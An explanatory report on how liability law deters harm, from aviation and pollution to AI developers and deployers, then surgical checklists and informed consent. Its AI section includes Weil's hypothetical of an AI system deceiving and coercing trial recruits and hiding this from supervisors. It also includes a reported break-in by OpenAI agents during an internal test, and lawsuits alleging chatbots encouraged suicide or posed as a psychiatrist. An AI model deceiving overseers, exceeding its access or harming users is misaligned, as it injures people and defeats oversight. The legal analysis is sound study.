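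Helland and Tabarrok use a model to explain what they expected. Suppose a crash would cost $1 million and the manufacturer has to pay 60% of it. The pilot then takes care as if a crash cost $400,000, and the manufacturer as if it cost $600,000, so both take too little. Shifting the whole loss to the pilot should make the pilot more careful and the manufacturer less so. On a plane that has already flown for 18 years, only the effect on the pilot remains.

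As soon as the Act passed, manufacturers were no longer liable for about 65% of the fleet. Lawsuits against them fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to about 80 in 2001. Helland and Tabarrok matched a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the federal registry with accident records from 1982 to 2003. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) gives the published estimate, a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. Owners of planes whose manufacturers were exempt flew them less, especially at night, and their pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

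Part of the improvement therefore came from flying less, which is a loss to people who wanted to fly. The study also can't show what would happen if manufacturers were never liable, because they still had to design planes to be safe for their first 18 years. It does support Calabresi's idea that liability should depend on who can prevent the accident, but airline passengers can't make a flight safer by giving up the right to sue.

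### Love Canal and Superfund

Hooker Chemical filled an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, with industrial waste in the 1940s and early 1950s. In 1953 it sold the site to the local school board for one dollar, under a deed that disclaimed responsibility for injuries from the chemicals. A school and houses went up on and around the dump. By 1978, waste was seeping into basements, and the government eventually relocated about 900 families.

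Congress responded in 1980 with the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, usually called Superfund. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a toxic site and bill those responsible, or order them to do the work. Current owners, some former owners, transporters and companies that sent waste there can all be liable, even for careful and lawful dumping before 1980. Courts can generally make any one of them pay the whole bill if the harm can't be divided among them. A disclaimer like Hooker's may shift the cost between buyer and seller, but it doesn't bind the government. A trust fund pays when the EPA can't find a solvent polluter.

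Superfund lets companies decide how to handle their waste but can make them pay to clean it up, whereas a discharge limit restricts pollution in advance. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, put the average cleanup cost at $43 million per site, and the work at Love Canal took 21 years and cost $400 million. They also describe three companies that faced EPA claims of between $2.1 billion and $4.8 billion. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it had claimed.

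Superfund also shows how expensive liability can be to administer. Jan Paul Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the RAND Corporation found in 1992 that legal fees and other transaction costs made up about 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims, and about 21% of what large industrial firms spent. Making each polluter liable for the whole bill helps the EPA recover its money, but it leads polluters to sue one another and their insurers over who should pay what.

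### Subsidiaries and their parents

Companies often put risky work into subsidiaries. A parent normally doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts, so a chemical company worth billions can own a plant through a subsidiary worth very little. Some federal appeals courts used to make a parent pay for clean-ups if it controlled the subsidiary or could control it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected that test and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

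The ruling changed the law only in parts of the country that had used the broader test. Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries' plants there with plants in areas where parents already had strong protection. To allow for differences between parents and between chemicals, they in effect compared plants that had the same owner or used the same substance. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies.

Over the next five years, plants whose parents gained protection increased toxic releases to the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer production changes that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution probably came from less care, not more production.

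The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already close to insolvency, which is consistent with the judgment-proof problem. A parent gains most from the ruling when its subsidiary is likely to run out of money. Investors seem to have noticed, because the shares of the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time of the Supreme Court hearing.

The study measures pounds of chemicals, so it doesn't show how many people became ill. Still, it is among the best evidence that liability makes companies more careful. Managers had to give up a known, immediate saving to avoid a clean-up bill that might arrive decades later, and more of them did so when the parent company's money was at risk.

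### Oil spills and liability caps

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Maritime law at the time gave fishermen no claim for lost income unless a spill had damaged their property, although courts made some exceptions. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made shipowners and operators strictly liable for clean-up costs and a wider range of losses, including lost profits. It also required the owners or operators of larger ships to show they could pay, and created a fund, financed by a tax on oil, to cover claims the polluter did not pay.

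In exchange for strict liability, Congress capped what the polluter owes. The original cap for a large tanker was $1,200 per gross ton. For a ship the size of the *Exxon Valdez*, that would have been under $150 million, while Exxon spent about $2 billion on the clean-up. The cap does not apply if the spill results from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule. Operators therefore have another reason to follow the rules, since one violation can make them liable for the whole loss.

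At the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, a separate cap for offshore drilling limited damages to $75 million on top of clean-up costs. BP waived the cap and eventually spent more than $65 billion on the disaster, including fines. A smaller driller might have gone bankrupt long before paying that much, so the same well could have been a much worse risk for the people of the Gulf coast if another company had owned it.

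The nuclear industry combines a liability cap with much more insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires each American nuclear plant to buy private cover, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to worry about safety at one another's plants. The industry owes nothing beyond that total, and Congress has to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

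### Insurance for fuel tanks

Filling stations are often too small to pay for a serious leak. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring their owners to show they could pay for clean-ups and harm to other people, typically up to $1 million per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to help, which the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* describes as a subsidy that did not reflect each station's risk. This gave owners little reason to replace rusting tanks.

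Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the mid-1990s, and owners had to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for old, leak-prone tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks at individual stations before and after the change, with neighbouring states as a check. They estimate that switching to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%, which prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved over $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm.

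For the owner in the earlier example, the leak was a distant possibility, but the higher premium was due every year. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work where fines and regulation do not. Small firms can escape a fine through bankruptcy, and may ignore a safety rule if inspectors rarely come. But an owner who has to carry insurance can't do business without satisfying the insurer. Regulators still have to check that every station has a policy, but that is easier than inspecting every tank.

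### Why the results differ

The evidence that liability has reduced harm seems clearer for polluters than for doctors. Part of the difference may come from how harm is measured. The EPA collects figures on toxic releases from each plant, while hospital deaths depend mostly on how ill the patients were. Malpractice law could prevent a modest number of injuries without the effect showing up in the studies that Mello and colleagues reviewed.

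But the legal arrangements differ too. Buried waste remains as evidence, and the EPA has the staff to look for whoever buried it, whereas an injured patient may never find out that a doctor made a mistake. Doctors can also protect themselves by ordering tests that do patients little good, while a company that wants to avoid a clean-up bill has to bury less waste.

Larger damages are therefore a weaker remedy than they may seem. In the New York example, raising compensation by 20% would raise the average cost of a $500,000 negligent injury from about $7,650 to $9,180. Doubling the proportion of negligent injuries that lead to a claim would raise it to $15,300. Larger damages would not affect a subsidiary with few assets, but making its parent liable or requiring it to carry insurance could have a large effect.

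Insurers have trouble pricing the risk of rare disasters. Michigan's insurers could price cover for fuel tanks well because thousands of tanks had already leaked. An insurer covering the plant with a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster would have almost no past losses to learn from, so it may not know whether a $20 million precaution halves the risk. It would have to rely on engineering tests and inspections, or refuse cover.

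## Liability applied to AI developers and deployers

Suppose a pharmacy chain's website has an AI assistant that a software firm built on a large developer's general-purpose model. Ruth, a customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin, asks what would help her sore knee, and the assistant suggests ibuprofen. Together the two drugs can cause internal bleeding. Ruth takes both for two weeks and is hospitalized with a bleeding stomach, which costs her $90,000 in bills and lost wages. If a pharmacist had given the advice, Ruth would have an ordinary negligence claim. Because the assistant gave it, there are three companies she might sue, and perhaps none of them can explain why it answered as it did.

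### Whom Ruth can sue

Ruth cannot sue the assistant, because software has no legal personality and owns nothing. Air Canada tried to use this to avoid liability in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. California now also bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

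German courts have issued preliminary rulings on allegedly false statements by AI systems. In September 2025, Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the campaign group Campact, and treated Grok's post as the company's own statement. In the same month, an association of doctors asked Frankfurt's regional court to stop Google from showing an AI summary of a surgical procedure above its search results. The court refused because it did not find the summary false when read as a whole, but it accepted that false summaries could in principle be an abuse of Google's market power.

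American plaintiffs tend to sue everyone involved in the product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. She alleged that her son felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot, and that the company neither told her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google. The companies agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

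Later plaintiffs have copied the approach. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* names both the company and its founders as defendants. A family's August 2026 suit also names Google, according to *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* by Gibbs Mura, the plaintiffs' law firm.

### What duty each company owes

English courts have decided very few cases about AI harm. The most detailed guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by a Ministry of Justice-backed group of lawyers. The Taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, a point Pinsent Masons made about the draft.

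The Taskforce expects companies to divide most of the risk among themselves by contract, and negligence law to apply where there is no contract. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm summary that Mondaq republished, explains how the duty of care weakens further up the supply chain. A radiologist owes a patient the same duty with or without AI, and the pharmacy is in a similar position toward Ruth. The software firm may owe her a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard to spot and harmful. A firm that has already sent out updates to fix safety problems is more likely to owe a duty, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against such updates.

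The Taskforce thinks the model's developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. This protects developers less than it seems to, because a developer would struggle to argue that questions about painkillers are an unforeseeable use of a chatbot. The software firm is in the worst position because it may have to compensate the pharmacy under their contract while the developer's standard terms prevent it from recovering the money.

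An organisation also keeps some duties when it relies on outside suppliers. A hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable care, and would then have to claim a contribution from that company. This rule suits patients, who did not choose the tool and may not know it exists.

Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. It covers foreseeable physical injury, including Ruth's bleeding. But if the assistant had instead tricked her out of $90,000, she would have no claim against the developer, even if it had never tested the model for fraud. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a remedial black hole. It exists because negligence law imposes a duty to prevent purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, and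 fraud requires an intent to deceive, which the developer did not have.

One solution is to treat the developer like an employer, who has to pay for employees' wrongs. Ramakrishnan objects that this would not cover a testing firm that missed the problem or a supplier of bad training data, because neither resembles the model's employer. He would instead have courts recognise a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

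Ramakrishnan's closest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let investors sue a bank for failing to supervise an employee who defrauded them. The bank should have known from the employee's record that he might commit fraud. A developer is more closely connected to its model's fraud than the bank was to its employee's, since the developer made the model. Ramakrishnan keeps the duty narrow. A general duty to avoid emotional distress, for example, could make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that people had grown attached to.

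### Whether the assistant is a product

Ruth might not have to prove carelessness if the assistant counts as a product, because manufacturers are strictly liable for some defects. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The federal judge in *Garcia* treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to Ruth's assistant, because the defect is what it told her.

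The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Companies are liable when a defective product causes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. A claimant can sue the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, which would include the developer of an AI model built into the product. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

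If a country misses the deadline, people there normally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. They have to use existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

In Europe, the developer could still object to Ruth's claim by arguing that its software worked and only the advice was wrong. It could cite a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. Ruth has a good answer, because the assistant's whole function is to produce the advice, whereas a newspaper prints an article that a person wrote.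 No court seems to have settled the point.

The directive also leaves out purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but Ashurst's *Digital Economy Soundbite* notes that the EU has scrapped it. A person who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty AI system has to rely mainly on national law.

### Proving a fault that nobody can explain

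Ruth's lawyers can try to prove the pharmacy negligent by examining what its people did, without anyone having to understand the model. The Taskforce considers professionals likely to be negligent if they fail to investigate an untested AI system before using it, or leave its output unsupervised. If nobody at the pharmacy tried a few dozen common drug combinations before launch, Ruth has a strong case. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that professionals may also be liable for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

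The developer would be harder to hold liable. It trained a model on enormous amounts of text and tested it in thousands of ways, so Ruth would need an expert to identify what it should have done differently. Ramakrishnan doubts she could easily find one. Many people who test models independently used to work for the large developers, may still own shares in those companies, and need their permission to test the next model.

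Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for AI models that behave in a clearly flawed way. Courts already allow something similar in other accidents. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window onto someone in the street, a jury can infer that somebody was careless, because barrels do not usually fall when people take care. Under the proposed doctrine, proof of the model's behaviour would be enough to get the case to a jury, which could then find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care.

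Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could recognise a malfunction by asking whether the behaviour would have been seriously unlawful if a person had done it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that urges a teenager to commit suicide meets both tests. Ruth's assistant probably meets only the second. A pharmacist's careless mistake is not usually a crime, but customers expect a pharmacy to warn them about dangerous combinations.

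A model that answers ten million questions about medicines will give some dangerous answers even if it is more accurate than most pharmacists, and under this doctrine any of those answers might look like a malfunction. The developer would have to defend each case with evidence of its testing. This is expensive, but it would also give developers a reason to test their models and keep records.

The EU directive similarly requires a court to presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, or if the company refuses a court order to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

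### Proving that the fault caused the harm

Ruth's chat log and receipt would probably show that she took the ibuprofen because of the assistant's answer. She also has to prove that the developer's carelessness led to that answer. This is difficult because a model's output is partly random, so the same question may get a different answer the next day.

Ruth's expert could put the question to the model many times. Suppose the released model recommends ibuprofen in 40 of 1,000 runs, and a version with the extra training a careful developer would have given it does so in 10. Carelessness then accounts for 30 of the 40 dangerous answers, or 75%, and Ruth wins, because a civil court requires her to show only that carelessness more likely than not caused her injury. But if the better version still gives 25 dangerous answers, carelessness accounts for 15 of the 40, or 37.5%, and she loses. Every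 other customer with the same evidence loses too, so the developer pays nothing even though its carelessness caused more than a third of the injuries.

The experiment also requires the original model, its instructions and the conversation. The companies control all three, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time of the trial. Rules on keeping logs and old model versions may therefore matter as much to people like Ruth as the rules on fault.

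Causation is also in dispute when a person's own decision comes between the output and the harm. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, and argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others are not liable, but they make exceptions. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on a single day in November 2025. In December, a bank acting for an estate sued over a man's killing of his mother, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions about her.

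### When the company runs out of money

Winning a lawsuit achieves little if the defendant is judgment-proof, like the chemical plant owner who could not pay for the disaster the plant risked. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company listed assets and liabilities each between $50 million and $100 million, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its banker had approached 28 possible buyers and investors. According to National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*, they liked the product and its users, but the lawsuits and investigations deterred them.

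Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character Technologies' technology, without the app or users' data. It had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters, puts their expected pay at $180 million over three years. *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026) explains that the lawsuits would stay with Character Technologies under the draft court order.

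In November, the judge let Character.AI's sale process go ahead over the objections of 41 states, but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees wanted. The states argue that Disney had secured the deal before the bankruptcy began (Archer (2026), in *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*). An affiliate of the private equity firm Octave backed a separate $10 million opening bid for other assets (Russ (2026), in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*). By 3 December, the company was seeking approval for two sales worth $44.7 million in total, and the states wanted another week before the hearing (Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

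Character.ai's bankruptcy filing generally halts families' lawsuits against the company. States can still seek orders that stop harmful conduct, but cannot collect fines or damages in the ordinary way. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes two state lawsuits. Kentucky accuses the company of leading children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania sued after a chatbot allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

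Families who have not been paid share what is left with other unsecured creditors. If the bankruptcy cost $15 million and those creditors proved claims of $90 million, they would receive about 33 cents for each dollar claimed, even with no secured debt ahead of them.

The case is not a clean test of the judgment-proof theory. The company was losing about $100 million a year and might have failed without any lawsuits. It also introduced new limits for minors while it was still solvent, so the threat of liability may have done some good.

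But the case shows how easily value can leave an AI company. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the technology and hire the founders, two months before Garcia sued. Disney expects to pay the former employees about four times what both sales would raise. Creditors can at least sell a polluter's plant, but they have no claim on what an AI company's engineers earn elsewhere.

The sale order could also protect Disney from claims about Character.AI's past conduct, though not from claims about chatbots that Disney builds itself. If buyers can routinely acquire a company's staff and technology without becoming liable to its victims, founders of small AI companies have less reason to fear liability. That makes the claims against Google more important, because they serve much the same purpose as making a parent company pay for its subsidiary's pollution, which Akey and Appel found made plant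 operators more careful.

### What insurers cover

Ruth's pharmacy probably has general liability insurance for injuries to customers, but the policy may not cover injuries caused by an AI system's advice. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that would remove cover for almost any claim connected with AI.

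Other insurers sell AI cover separately. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses when AI systems underperform, and the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Separate policies could improve safety, as private insurance did for Michigan's fuel tanks, because the insurer can charge more to cover a poorly tested assistant. If a pharmacy's general policy excludes AI and it has no separate cover, both the pharmacy and its customers are worse off than before.

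Insurers have good reason to be cautious. If 5,000 pharmacies use the same model, one faulty update could injure customers at all of them in the same week, and an insurer that covered them all would face thousands of claims. Leaking fuel tanks don't pose this problem, because a leak at one station does not cause leaks at others. The largest developers also have trouble buying enough cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure.

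### Fault standards in federal bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether Ruth's assistant is a product by classifying AI systems as products nationwide. People injured by these systems could sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design or poor warnings, and for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system even without proof of carelessness. A deployer such as the pharmacy would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system.

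Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act a year later. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on 1 October. The bill concerns hacking, so it would not help Ruth. As MeriTalk describes it, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. That is essentially a negligence standard, which is low for a crime that Murphy says could send executives to prison.

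Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage. Recklessness normally means ignoring a risk one is aware of, so judges would have to decide whether the word describes the operator's state of mind or the agent's behaviour.

The bill would fill a gap in products liability. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was running them in an internal test and had not sold them to anyone. Ramakrishnan argues that products liability does not cover such internal uses, though ordinary negligence does.

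Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so he might veto either bill.

### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Some AI accidents could be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that courts can deal with this by charging companies for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them.

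In Weil's example, a company asks an AI system to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting them honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. The drug seriously harms 100 participants, each of whom loses $100,000, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But a system that deceives its supervisors might have done something far worse. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $2 billion. Weil would add that amount as punitive damages, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

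American courts would resist such an award. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil's proposal would require changing that rule. The award is also 200 times the ordinary damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Weil replies that some precedents allow higher multiples and that state courts or legislatures could make the reform, but a statute cannot override a constitutional limit.

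The amount of punitive damages is also hard to get right. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, the damages would fall to $200 million. Weil accepts that the chance is hard to estimate, but argues that a regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, when deciding how strict to be. A jury would make it later, after seeing how the system failed.

The award may also be too small to deter. Suppose only one in ten deployments of such a system leads to a warning accident and a successful lawsuit. The company then expects to pay a tenth of the $2 billion award, or $200 million, for a risk that costs society $2 billion. Correcting for this would require an award of $20 billion, which many companies could not pay. Weil concedes that his proposal works poorly if warning accidents are rare, or if companies can prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of large ones.

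Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to convince an insurer that it was safe or convince investors to put up the money. Weil rejects a cap on liability like the one nuclear operators have. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so developers should bear the whole risk. Compulsory insurance is probably the most practical part of his proposal for small companies, but it is less useful against a $1 trillion loss, which no insurer could cover.

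### Innovation, delay and secrecy

Critics of strict liability worry that it will stop companies from releasing useful products. Nelson and Drews, for example, blamed liability for most of the collapse in sales of small aircraft. Weil replies that developers who have to pay for the harm their systems cause will hold back only when the risks exceed the benefits.

Ramakrishnan points out that the developer receives only part of the benefit of releasing a model. Suppose a model that finds software flaws would save the public $500 million and earn its developer $50 million, while criminals would use it to do $100 million of damage despite reasonable safeguards. Releasing it is clearly worthwhile, but under strict liability for misuse, the developer would pay $100 million to earn $50 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would release the model with the safeguards.

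In response, Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly with grants, tax credits and prizes. That would work if governments could tell which models deserved the money, but this requires much of the same knowledge as writing good rules, and he doubts that regulators understand the technology well enough to do that. His argument about research is stronger. Negligence law requires developers only to adopt established precautions, and nobody has yet established how to make very capable systems reliable. A developer that must pay for every accident has a reason to look for better methods.

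Courts are also slow. Garcia's case took about 15 months to settle without a trial, and developers release several generations of models in that time. Weil responds that companies act on the liability they expect, so legislatures should set out the rules before cases arise. The reply is sound, but relying on legislatures loses one of tort law's main attractions, judges' ability to apply it to a new technology without a statute.

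Ramakrishnan raises two objections that a better liability rule would not easily remove. First, a developer that already owes more than it can pay has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a riskier product that might earn enough to save it. Second, liability punishes companies for learning about their own products. If the developer had tested its model on warfarin and recorded the dangerous answers, Ruth's lawyers could have used the results against it, whereas a company that had not tested would have had less to hand over. This second problem matters more for AI than for most products because outsiders depend heavily on developers to learn about the risks.

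Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could reduce the problem by raising damages for developers that failed to investigate and disclose accidents or did not hire independent evaluators, and perhaps by making directors pay personally after a catastrophe. He doubts these measures would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing, and that independent experts need legal power to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

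## Interface rules in medicine, aviation, finance and environmental protection

A negligence case usually follows an injury, and the parties argue, often years later, about how careful someone was. Interface rules apply earlier, for example when a surgeon is about to cut or a broker's computer is about to send an order. Enforcers check whether a required step took place, which is usually easier than finding out why someone skipped it.

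| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | A doctor proposes a treatment | Telling the patient about important risks and alternatives | A court, if an injured patient sues |
| Surgical checklist | Three set points in an operation | Confirming safety steps aloud | Mostly the hospital itself |
| Cockpit control shapes | A manufacturer seeks approval for a design | Knobs that pilots can tell apart by touch | The aviation regulator, before approval |
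| Ban on non-essential talk | Taxi, take-off, landing and most flight below 10,000 feet | Doing only what safe flight requires | Mostly the crew; investigators after a crash |
| Market access rule | A broker sends an order to an exchange | Automatic checks for errors and excessive risk | The broker every year; the regulator occasionally |
| Discharge permit | A factory releases pollutants into a river | Staying within numerical limits | The factory's own measurements, plus inspectors |

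### Consent before treatment

In 1959, the surgeon William Spence proposed to operate on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with pain between his shoulder blades. Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, and Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. He did not mention the roughly 1% risk of paralysis. She signed the consent form only after the surgery. Canterbury fell in the hospital the day after the operation and ended up partly paralysed.

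In 1972, most American courts judged whether a doctor had told a patient enough by what other doctors would have disclosed. The D.C. Circuit rejected that test in *Canterbury v. Spence*. Judge Spottswood Robinson wrote that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding on the treatment. Doctors could stay silent in an emergency, or if disclosure would seriously harm the patient. About half the American states now use a version of this test, while the rest still rely on medical custom.

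Under Robinson's test, an injured patient must also prove that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment after a proper warning. Spence ultimately won the case, according to Canterbury's obituary in Valley News, but the 1972 ruling became a foundation of informed consent.

British courts took longer to change. *Explaining the risks*, by the law firm Brodies, describes how the 1985 House of Lords decision in *Sidaway* let doctors keep quiet about a risk if a responsible body of medical opinion would have done the same. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that approach in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

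Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not warn her. According to Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the doctor thought that most women would choose a caesarean if they knew of the risk, and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with serious disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. It found that Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean if warned, and she received £5.25 million for her son.

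The doctor had meant to protect her patients, but that was no defence. Doctors still have some control over what patients hear. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor has to discuss only reasonable alternative treatments, and that responsible medical opinion determines which ones are reasonable.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization published a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. The team stops to go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm, for example, that they know about any allergies, that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, and that no sponge or needle is missing. Surgeons have to confirm which operation they are about to perform, even if they consider the pause a waste of time.

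Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff took all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked with 34.2% of patients before the change and 56.7% afterwards.

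Ontario provided a much larger test, because its health ministry made hospitals report publicly from July 2010 how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals, covering the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

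### Why the checklist studies disagree

Ontario's teams may have ticked the boxes without doing all the checks. The compliance figures of at least 98% after June 2010 came from the province's hospitals themselves. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises.

For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched videos of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the medical records, but only 47% according to the videos. The researchers counted an item only if somebody mentioned it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. But the pause before the first cut typically lasted about 40 seconds, and in nine operations the team skipped the final check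 altogether.

Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. The risk of death fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. This comparison probably exaggerates the checklist's benefit, because teams are more likely to skip it in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger.

The eight hospitals in the 2009 study also had more help. Haynes and colleagues told each one where its care fell short, distributed a training video and visited in person. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals reported using some special intervention or educational programme. Ontario's patients were at lower risk too, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. About 61% of procedures there were day cases, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals.

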